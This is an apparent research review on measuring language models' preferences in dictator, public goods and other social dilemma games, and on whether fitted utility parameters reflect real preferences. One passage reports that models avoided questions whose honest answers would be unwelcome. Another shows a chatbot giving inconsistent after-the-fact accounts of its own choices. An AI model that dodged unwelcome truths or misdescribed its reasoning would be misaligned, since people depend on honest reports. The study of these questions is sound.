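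The games are social dilemmas, in which the best choice for one player can leave both worse off. The model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In every round, each player receives 10 tokens and chooses a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes pays part of its value back to that player and part to the partner. If those parts are 0.6 and 0.8, contributing a token costs 0.4 and gives the partner 0.8.
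- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept unless their joint contributions reach a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock. Heavy use lowers the return for both and can destroy the stock for good.

Each choice also changed an environmental score, which didn't count towards either player's earnings. For each game, the researchers drew 500 scenarios with different numbers of rounds, starting payoffs, returns, environmental stakes and partners. They ran 100 of these ten times each to measure how much a model's answers varied, and ran the rest once. The prompt always included the partner's rule, such as contributing five tokens every round or copying the model's previous choice, so the model didn't have to infer it.

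### Telling preferences from poor planning

Apart from a constant that sets the units, the utility function is

U = m × [(1 − a) × own + a × other] − q × |own − other| + e × environment

The weights m, q and e are for money, inequality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. The altruism share, a, divides the weight on money between the two players. When a is 0, all of that weight goes to the model's own payoff, and when a is 0.5, it is split equally. A positive q lowers the value of outcomes with unequal payoffs, and a negative q raises it.

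A model's choices also depend on how well it plans. Suppose that in a public goods game, each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player, and the model's partner copies its previous contribution. For each token it contributes, the model loses 0.4 now and gains 0.8 in the next round. A selfish model that plans ahead should therefore contribute everything until the last round if its discount factor, δ, is above 0.5. A selfish model that considers only the current round contributes nothing. Both models have the same preferences, but a researcher who assumed perfect planning could mistake the difference in their contributions for a difference in values.

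Abels and colleagues therefore estimate several kinds of imperfection together with the preferences. Their rule for the probability of a choice is

Pr = (1 − l) × [(1 − s) × Pr(full) + s × Pr(short)] + l/11

Pr(full) is the probability of that choice if the model plans to the end of the game, discounting later rounds by δ. Pr(short) is the probability if it considers only the current round, and s is how often it does that. Both probabilities work like the random utility model, with an adjustable noise level and an added tendency to repeat or avoid the previous number. The lapse rate, l, is how often the model picks one of the eleven numbers at random.

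The researchers use a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and gives more weight to those that make the observed choices likely. If short-sightedness and selfishness explain a low contribution equally well, the estimates of both become less certain. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting all the parameters together doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate preferences from planning errors.

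### Generous in the tasks, selfish in the games

In the control condition, the prompt had no instructions about what to value. All three models had an altruism share of about 0.5 in the tasks and close to zero in every game. Environmental weights were also high in the tasks and mostly much lower in the games. Inequality weights were close to zero in both.

The two altruism shares imply very different behaviour in the public goods game with returns of 0.6 and 0.8. Each token a model contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.4 and raises its partner's by 0.8. A model that values both payoffs equally therefore gains 0.2 per token (half of 0.8 minus half of 0.4) and should contribute all ten. A model that values only its own payoff should contribute nothing unless the partner will reward it later.

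To check whether the difference mattered, Abels and colleagues used the parameters from the tasks to predict choices in the last round of each game. No later rounds remain, so poor planning can't explain a wrong prediction. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted in every game. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept much more and left their partner with much less. Partners did better in the other two games, but this doesn't necessarily show generosity, because a selfish player may also want to prevent a shared loss or avoid overusing a resource.

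The description of the partner might explain some of this. The recipient in the tasks depends entirely on the model's decision, whereas the partner in the games receives ten tokens of its own every round and follows a rule stated in the prompt, which may make it sound like a program. A model might give up some of its own payoff to help a person but not to help such a partner. Abels and colleagues also used only one description of each game, and rewording a game can change models' choices a lot.

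### Why an equal split needs so little inequality aversion

A model that values both payoffs equally will split a fixed pot in half if it has even a slight dislike of gaps between them. The near-zero inequality weights can therefore be consistent with the Federal Reserve dictator game, where most of the fitted guilt parameters were above 1. The table shows how three choosers score divisions of $100. "Gap penalty" is the inequality weight divided by the weight on money (q/m), or how much the chooser values shrinking the gap by a dollar.

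| Own payoff / other's payoff | Values both equally, no gap penalty | Values both equally, gap penalty 0.02 | Selfish, gap penalty 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 / $0 | 50 | 48 | 98 |
| $70 / $30 | 50 | 49.2 | 69.2 |
| $50 / $50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $30 / $70 | 50 | 49.2 | 29.2 |

A chooser who values the other player's money as much as their own finds every division equally good, so a penalty of two cents per dollar of gap is enough to make the even split the best option. A selfish chooser would need a penalty of more than 50 cents per dollar to choose it.

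Fehr and Schmidt's guilt parameter, β, equals the altruism share plus the gap penalty, and their envy parameter, α, equals the gap penalty minus the altruism share. The chooser in the third column therefore has an envy parameter of −0.48 and a guilt parameter of 0.52, which is just above the 0.5 needed for an equal split and comes mostly from the altruism share.

Such a small penalty can produce regular equal splits only if there is very little noise, and the dictator-game data can't rule that out. If Phi 4's noise parameter, λ, is 0.01 instead of the published 0.31, an altruism share of about 0.48 and a gap penalty of about 0.05 fit its offers as well as the published guilt and envy parameters do. The offers are therefore as consistent with an altruist who weighs both payoffs almost equally and slightly dislikes gaps as with someone strongly averse to inequality. Abels and colleagues tested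 different models, so their results can't show which description is right for Phi 4.

The preferences fitted to the games don't explain equal splits, because a model with an altruism share and an inequality weight both near zero would keep the whole pot.

One of the fifteen tasks, the Equality Equivalence Test, can separate altruism from inequality aversion because some of its options give the chooser less than the other person. Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (*Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*, 2019) gave a version of it to a large sample of Danes. One question offered either 50 kroner each, or 52 for the chooser and 75 for the other person. An altruist takes the second option, while an inequality-averse chooser with average human envy gives up 2 kroner to keep the payoffs equal.

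Altruism and inequality aversion are both common among people. Of the 650 Danes who answered consistently, 32 percent were altruists and 23 percent were inequality-averse. *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) reports that inequality aversion was the more common type in four Swiss data sets, at 45 to 53 percent, compared with 30 to 42 percent for altruism.

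Abels and colleagues' utility function applies the same inequality penalty whether the model is ahead or behind, and it doesn't allow a negative altruism share. Envy can therefore never exceed guilt, although Fehr and Schmidt assumed that envy is at least as large as guilt. Fitting the average person in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis would require an altruism share of −0.07. If a model disliked being behind but didn't mind being ahead, a single penalty would have to fit both cases, so the estimate could understate the model's envy.

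### Models told what to value

Abels and colleagues also wrote 24 personas that described in ordinary language how much the model should care about its own money, other people's money, equality and the environment. One persona cared about none of these. For the other 23, the correlation between the fitted and intended weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the tasks.

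The table shows the average estimates for some of the most extreme instructions.

| Instruction | Intended weight | Games | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value others' money, not your own, for its own sake | Altruism share 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Value your own money, not others', for its own sake | Altruism share 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Care only about equality | Inequality 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Care only about making the gap larger | Inequality −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
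| Care only about money | Money 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Care only about the environment | Environment 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

These results make the control estimates more credible. The method finds strong inequality aversion when the model is prompted to show it, so the near-zero weights without instructions don't mean the method can't detect it. The tasks can also produce altruism shares close to 0 or 1, so the control figure of about 0.5 isn't just the midpoint of the range the researchers assumed at the start.

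Intended weights were harder to recover when they were moderate. In the games, intended money weights of one third and one half gave nearly identical average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. The correlations are high partly because so many of the intended weights are extreme. The environmental figure for the games also combines very different estimates, 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

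### Predicting one game from another

Within each game, Abels and colleagues fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest. They compared its predictions with those of a version that took the persona's instructions literally but still allowed for planning errors. The full model was significantly better in every game on all six measures of accuracy, so the language models departed from their instructions in ways that carried over to new scenarios. A version that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning also did worse than the full model.

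They then used the parameters fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. Their benchmark was a perfect planner with the persona's intended preferences. In most comparisons, the transferred parameters predicted at least as many choices correctly as the benchmark did. The benchmark did modestly better at predicting Qwen's choices in the common-pool dilemma, and Muse's choices in the public goods game when the parameters came from the common-pool dilemma.

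The collective-risk dilemma was the best source for predicting behaviour in the other two games. It predicted each of them better than the other available source did, for all three models and on all six measures. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because it shares features with both games. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a bad outcome for both players, as in the common-pool dilemma. Predictions of the public goods game from the common-pool dilemma were less accurate than the benchmark on payoffs and environmental results for every model.

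The benchmark is fairly easy to beat. It gives almost no probability to any choice but the best one, so measures based on probabilities penalise it heavily whenever a model chooses anything else. The share of correct predictions avoids this problem. But the researchers transferred the planning and noise parameters as well as the preferences, so some of the improvement may come from knowing how a model makes mistakes.

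More importantly, these comparisons used only models with personas, and the persona was in the prompt for both games. A model told to care only about equality may act consistently because it follows the same instruction twice. Such consistency helps someone predict an assistant's behaviour without seeing its instructions, but it is weaker evidence about the preferences of a model without a persona. In the control condition, altruism was close to zero in all three games, while the environmental weight varied.

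Zhang and colleagues found another kind of transfer by changing a model's internal activations. They derived a steering vector from the dictator game and applied it in other games. In a trust game, an investor decides how much to send to another player, who receives a multiple of it and can return some. Adding the vector raised the average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of the investor's money, and subtracting it lowered the investment to 2.8 percent. The vector also moved choices in the expected direction in ultimatum and public goods games.

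These games therefore seem to share some internal mechanisms in the model. But the model ordinarily invested 16.4 percent, far less than the 46.4 percent it gave away as dictator. A model's generosity in one game may therefore be a poor guide to its generosity in another, even if the same internal direction makes it more generous in both.

### People are hard to predict too

Researchers use preference tasks on people partly because the scores can be related to behaviour elsewhere. One such task measures social value orientation, the weight a person gives to others' welfare relative to their own. Saponara, Abels and colleagues note in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) that it correlates with human cooperation in the centipede game, where a shared pot grows as long as players cooperate. But measures of inequality aversion have a mixed record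 of predicting behaviour in other games, even in people.

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same people play four games and analysed the choices of 61 players. They calculated each person's envy from refusals in an ultimatum game and guilt from choices between keeping £20 and equal payoffs. They then used the Fehr–Schmidt formula to predict the players' other decisions, including those in a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first.

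| Decision | Who should do it | Number who should | Number who did | Among those who should | Among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | Guilt above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute to the public good | Guilt above 0.3 | 41 | 44 | 31 of 41 | 13 of 20 |
| Cooperate as first mover | Envy below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Return the first mover's cooperation | Guilt above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

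(The ultimatum row leaves out two people who offered more than half. The first three predictions also depend on what people expect the other player to do.)

In the first three rows, the formula roughly predicts how many people will do something but not which people. For example, 33 people had enough guilt to offer half and 29 people offered half, but only 18 were in both groups. In the last row, far fewer people returned cooperation than the formula predicted, but those with more guilt were more likely to do so.

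Subjects who returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also tended to offer more in the ultimatum game and contribute more to the public good, so they weren't choosing at random. Blanco and colleagues think the formula captures different motives in different games, such as a dislike of unequal payoffs in one and a wish to return a favour in another. If someone can have one motive without the other, a parameter estimated from one game may predict little about how that person behaves in another.

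Other studies of people have predicted behaviour more successfully. Hedegaard and colleagues used answers to the Equality Equivalence Test to predict whether people would honour trust in one game and how much they had contributed to a public good more than a year earlier. The answers predicted behaviour better than any of 21 other characteristics, including measures of personality and cognitive ability. Gifts in a standard dictator game predicted behaviour poorly.

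In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) sorted 174 Swiss students into three preference types. The types helped predict how the students would respond to trust and to fair or unfair treatment in further games. Students of one type cared about others' money only when they themselves had less, which implied that they would never repay trust, but they sometimes did. Fehr and colleagues used three types to correctly predict 66.5 to 72.5 percent of held-out choices. Those choices were all further divisions of money, and predicting those from a division task is easier than predicting behaviour in a game.

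Abels and colleagues included both the Equality Equivalence Test and the choices that Bruhin and colleagues had used, so tasks that help predict people's behaviour failed to predict how much the three language models would keep for themselves. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human studies mostly tested whether people who were more generous in one task were also more generous in another. The control condition tested whether the tasks gave the right level of generosity for each model, which is closer to predicting how many people will cooperate than which ones.

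The tasks predicted behaviour in the games better when each persona was treated as a separate subject, which is closer to the comparison made with human subjects. For Gemma and Qwen, personas that looked more altruistic in the tasks tended to look more altruistic in the games too. The tasks also tracked differences in inequality aversion closely, but they were less reliable for the weights on money and the environment.

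## Do the parameters reflect preferences?

Researchers disagree about what a fitted parameter describes. Some treat it as a convenient summary of a model's choices, and others as a sign of what the model values. Sceptics think it mostly reflects the format of the question, or that the model is reporting what a person would do. Better data could settle some of these disagreements, but others would continue even if everyone knew what a model would choose in every possible game, because researchers use the word "preference" to mean different things.

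### A pattern of choices or a state of mind

Economists argued about this long before language models existed. On the behavioural account, associated with Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference, saying that a person prefers A to B means only that they would choose A over B. A utility function summarises such choices, and nothing in the person's head has to correspond to it.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects this account in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He defines a preference as an overall comparative evaluation of the options, which leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs. Different preferences can therefore lead to the same choice. For example, Phi 4's offer of 40 percent in the Federal Reserve dictator game could reflect concern for the other player, or a mistaken belief that it would lose the pot if the other player refused.

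Dietrich and List (2016) also defend the mental account in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*. They compare preferences to unobservable things that other sciences accept because their best theories need them. Physicists, for example, infer electrons from tracks in a detector but don't define an electron as a track. Similarly, choices are evidence of a preference, and other evidence can count too. For a language model, that could include its internal activity.

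### Preferences without wanting

Cook and colleagues start from the behavioural account, which holds that regular choices are enough for a preference. On that account, models can have preferences in the economist's sense without wanting anything. Cook and colleagues describe what they measure as "a structured account of how [models] respond to incentives, norms, and context".

A pattern in a model's choices can matter in practice whether or not the model wants anything. Buchanan and Foster point out that if a model manages someone's money and its choices go in a circle, other traders can exploit it. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap to an option it prefers. After three swaps it holds what it started with and has lost three dollars.

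The weakness of this view is that a model can easily be consistent, even by always giving away 50 points, without yielding a meaningful number. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* acknowledges that none of its fifteen tasks can determine all of the preference parameters alone, so it combines the tasks. On the behavioural account, "offers about half of a fixed pot" is a safer description of Phi 4 than "has a guilt parameter of 1.48", because many other values fit its offers equally well.

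Cook and colleagues don't keep strictly to this account. When they review earlier research, they write that training on human feedback "can obscure authentic preferences". If a preference is just a pattern of choices, the trained model's choices are its preferences, and there are no others for training to obscure. The distinction between an authentic preference and a trained habit makes sense only if a preference is something that produces choices.

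### From coherent choices to values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a stronger claim. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They used 500 outcomes, which form almost 125,000 possible pairs, and asked about a selection of pairs in both orders. They then assumed that each outcome x has a utility that varies around an average, μₓ, with variance σₓ²:

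Pr(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 50 percent when the averages are equal and 84 percent when the fraction in brackets is 1. Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this one includes no theory of what makes an outcome attractive and gives each outcome two numbers of its own. A good fit is still informative, because 1,000 numbers can't reproduce every possible set of choices among so many pairs.

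In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. Simple probes could predict the models' utilities from their activations. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers argue that choices this coherent reflect an internal ranking, that the ranking increasingly guides decisions, and that models therefore have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

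But a model can rank things coherently without the ranking reflecting its values. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked models which of two US cities had more people. A single ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers. The same kind of mathematics would assign New York a high utility, but that wouldn't mean the model valued New York. Mazeika and colleagues asked for preferences instead of facts, but a model could still answer coherently by judging which outcome most people would prefer.

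Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They think values should also carry over to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote six variations of each, three less attractive and three more attractive. They compared all seven versions with 30 other statements. A model that values the outcome should choose it at least as often when it becomes more attractive.

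| Model | Win rate never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. But Ajayi and colleagues used a temperature of 0, so random sampling should explain few of the dips. Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one. In experiments on patience, the equivalent test is to raise the later payment and check that the model never becomes less willing to wait.

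A ranking can also predict a model's choices without motivating its behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models, and these rankings predicted an average of 94 percent of new choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Language-model judges compared work done for an outcome the writer had ranked high with work done for one it had ranked low.

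The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which was no better than chance. Work done after an explicit instruction to try hard beat work done without one 76.8 percent of the time, so the models could do better and the judges could tell. The models' work got worse when the money would go to something harmful, so they didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings don't act as incentives. But a conscientious translator with a favourite charity would do equally good work whichever charity got the fee. We expect desires to make us try harder, and the experiment suggests that the models' rankings don't do this, but it doesn't show that the models had no preferences. A similar experiment on inequality aversion could compare a model's work for a bonus shared equally with its work for one shared unequally.

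Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models do the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences. In one experiment, a model could do a set number of items or twice as many. For tasks with the same output length, models chose the smaller number more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

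This is an improvement on hypothetical money, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of missing incentives. Economists pay human subjects because they already know that people care about money. Having to sort 160 words is a penalty only for someone who minds sorting words, and the experiment is supposed to find out whether a model does. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain tasks and take no position on whether models have experiences. Their results fit that definition well, but they don't show that a model that avoids sorting is bored by it.

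### When the format decides the answer

If an answer reflects a trait of the model, it should stay the same when only the question's format changes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models 180 opinion-survey questions, sometimes reversing the order of the possible answers and sometimes asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

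Khan and colleagues also challenged one of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues' calculation that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When Khan and colleagues required GPT-4o to choose between countries, it also ranked some above others. When they added a "No preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison. They conclude that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

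The neutral answer could be a product of training. Most people would expect a chatbot to say that all lives are equal, and a biased person might give the same answer. But the ranking might be only a tie-break that appears when the model has to choose. A tie-break should disappear as soon as one option saves more lives, so an experimenter could distinguish it from a real preference by keeping the neutral option and varying the number of lives each choice saves.

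Experiments on time discounting could also offer a neutral option. Suppose a model takes $54 today over $60 in 111 days when it has to choose, but answers "no preference" when it can, whether the later sum is $60, $70 or $80. The forced choice would yield an estimate of its discount rate, k, even though the model had shown no clear trade-off between money and time.

A model whose answers change with the format may still have an underlying trait. People's survey answers also depend on the scale and on whether they see the options together or separately. The importance of format effects depends on how large they are compared with the differences the researcher wants to measure, and this varies by model. A new layout changed Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion 60-fold but barely affected Gemma 4's. Khan and colleagues accept that stable preferences may exist in specific circumstances and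 don't claim that all such tests are invalid.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge what a person would pay for various items. A person who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent between keeping the first and exchanging it for the second plus $10. The models' judgments weren't consistent in this way, and a single utility function couldn't summarise them faithfully. Repeated sampling wouldn't solve this problem. Because the judgments were about someone else's preferences, they are better evidence about the method than about what the models themselves prefer.

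### Several orderings in one model

Inconsistent answers might come from several orderings, each consistent on its own. Chawla and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models with four kinds of comparison: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In the dilemmas, the models had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit.

The test uses a property of every random utility model in which the noise is independent and follows the same distribution for each option. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, A should beat C at least 70 percent of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule by more than chance would explain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing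 the old woman rather than the athlete. Holding the wording and the order of the options fixed didn't remove the inconsistencies.

A mixture of orderings can produce such a pattern. Suppose a model ranks three options A-B-C in a third of its answers, B-C-A in another third and C-A-B in the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but overall A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ordering in most cases.

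Answers in the dictator game may come from a simpler mixture of selfish choices and equal splits. Several models in the Federal Reserve study seem to offer zero or half often, and amounts in between rarely. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can't produce this pattern with a single guilt parameter. Between zero and half, it makes larger offers steadily more likely if guilt is above 0.5, and steadily less likely if guilt is below 0.5. If the answers are a mixture, an average guilt parameter would describe neither kind of choice. Researchers would need many answers to one fixed prompt to confirm this, because the two clusters might come from different wordings.

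Several orderings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. The mixture needed nearly five orderings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, even though those questions have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular cities. They claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings, and they acknowledge that related errors across comparisons could produce a similar pattern. The mixture also doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. It found only one ordering for Gemma 4 31B in the moral dilemmas, although that model's answers were inconsistent there too.

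### Reporting what people do

The parameters may instead describe people's preferences. A model that answers by predicting what someone would choose could give orderly, human-like answers even if it had no preferences of its own.

Mazyaki and colleagues used eight questions, each offering a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 in the last. DeepSeek's chatbot said it would start choosing to wait at question 7, when the earlier payment was 14 cents, which implies a weekly discount factor of 0.89 to 0.91. It initially explained this as what it would prefer, but when the researchers asked how it knew, it replied that it had no personal preferences and no use for money.

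It then called the task a classic experiment for measuring discount rates and mentioned the economist David Laibson. It wrote that it had estimated a rate commonly observed in such experiments and "simulated what a likely human response would be". When given the questions again, it switched at question 5, which implies a weekly discount factor of 0.93 to 0.95. It explained that both answers were within the normal human range.

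This explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how the chatbot reached its answer. The original prompt asked only for a number, and the chatbot gave the explanation later, in response to a different question. It also wrote that it had calculated the increase from 14 to 20 cents as about 30 percent, when it is 43 percent. It could have made that mistake while choosing, but it could equally have invented the calculation afterwards.

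Gemini first attributed its answer to "a personal valuation of a 33% return over three weeks", but when the researchers asked how it knew, it denied preferring either option. Developers also train chatbots in how to describe themselves, so we can't treat Gemini's denial as better evidence than its earlier claim to have a preference.

The choices themselves provide some support for simulation. Telling a model to answer as a heroin user raised its discount rate, much as heroin users' rates are higher than other people's. Mazeika and colleagues also offered models $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. They interpret hyperbolic discounting as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but a model that imitated people would produce the same curve. (The shape doesn't show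 patience either. With a k of 0.25 per day, $100 in a year is worth about $1 today.)

The dictator game results are harder to explain this way, because most of the models in the Federal Reserve study gave away more than the average person does. They might have been simulating someone else, such as an unusually fair person or an ideal assistant. But the simulation view can explain any result if one can choose a different character to fit each one, so it needs independent evidence of which character the model is playing.

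To test whether a model is predicting what people would choose, an experimenter could describe the choices of a fictional group of people before asking the model to choose for itself. If the model is predicting people, it should become more patient when the group is patient. It might also just copy numbers from the description, so the group's choices should involve different sums and delays from the model's.

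Evidence from inside a model may fit both the simulation and realist views. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that tracked which tasks the model would choose. Adding this direction to the activations changed the choices, which is good evidence that it helps cause them. A probe trained on the ordinary assistant's choices could also predict and steer those of an evil persona whose preferences were roughly the reverse. The model therefore seems to use some of the same internal representations for different characters' preferences, but this leaves open whether a preference belongs to the model or to the character.

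### Disagreements about evidence and about words

Suppose a guilt parameter of 0.7 predicted a model's choices under every wording, currency and multiplier. Suppose researchers also found an internal state that tracked the gap between the payoffs, and changing that state changed the model's offers. The objections about format and multiple orderings would then no longer apply to that model, so they are disagreements about evidence. Much of the dispute over simulation is also about evidence, because a model predicting other people should react differently to new information about them than a model acting on its own preferences.

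Even if Cook et al. and Mazeika et al. both accepted all of these findings, they could still disagree about whether the model wanted equality. Cook et al. hold that models don't want anything, which assumes that wanting requires sentience, and no dictator game can test for sentience. Mazeika et al. describe AI systems as "genuinely possessing their own goals and values" on the basis of coherent choices and internal representations. Hausman would presumably have a different requirement, that the internal state be an overall evaluation of the options.

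Similarly, models can have preferences, as Wang and colleagues found, without being motivated by them, as Zhou and Ackerman found. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model reliably chooses some tasks over others, while Zhou and Ackerman tested whether it works harder for outcomes it ranks highly.

More of this evidence is relevant to what a model wants if interpretationism is correct. This philosophical theory holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best overall sense of its behaviour. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used it to examine what ChatGPT wants. An interpretationist would consider a model's choices alongside what it seems to believe and do elsewhere. A model that splits a pot equally but keeps nearly everything in a cooperation game would be harder to interpret as wanting equality. Someone who thinks that desires must be felt could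 deny that a model wants equality, however well that interpretation fits its behaviour.

The table compares the main cases with the four claims a parameter might support: that it summarises a model's choices, predicts choices in new situations, corresponds to an internal cause, or reflects the model's preferences.

| Case | Summary | Prediction | Internal cause | Wanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve dictator game | Good for average offers, poor for guilt and envy | Weak: many offers fell in a currency trade | Steering changed offers, but may have acted like an instruction | Not tested; Cook and colleagues deny it |
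| Ultimatum games | Good for some responders | Weak: one model's offers and refusals needed different envy parameters | Limited: a vector from the dictator game changed choices | Not tested |
| Money now or later | Good on the questionnaire for some models | Weak: Qwen3-4B's k was about seven times higher in a direct search | Located where one model processes time horizons, but not a level of patience | Not tested |
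| Job search | Good for larger models' thresholds, poor for most discount factors | Weak: most discount factors changed with the wording | Mixed: steering moved Phi 4 but not Gemma 3 | Not tested; the prompt set the goal |
| Investments | Good for rankings, poor for strength of preference | Varied: a new layout barely affected Gemma 4 but transformed Llama's estimate | Training produced the intended risk aversion in Llama | Not tested |
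| Cooperation games | Good within each game | Poor from the preference tasks to the games without a persona, better with one | Not tested | Not tested |
| Choices between world outcomes | Good for fixed outcomes | Good for new pairs, weaker when the outcomes themselves changed | Probes could read the ranking, which doesn't show that it caused choices | Disputed: preferred outcomes didn't improve the models' work |
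| Choices between tasks | Good, after correcting for position | Partly tested: a probe followed choices across personas | Strongest in Gemma 3 27B, where steering changed choices | Wang and colleagues take no position on experience |
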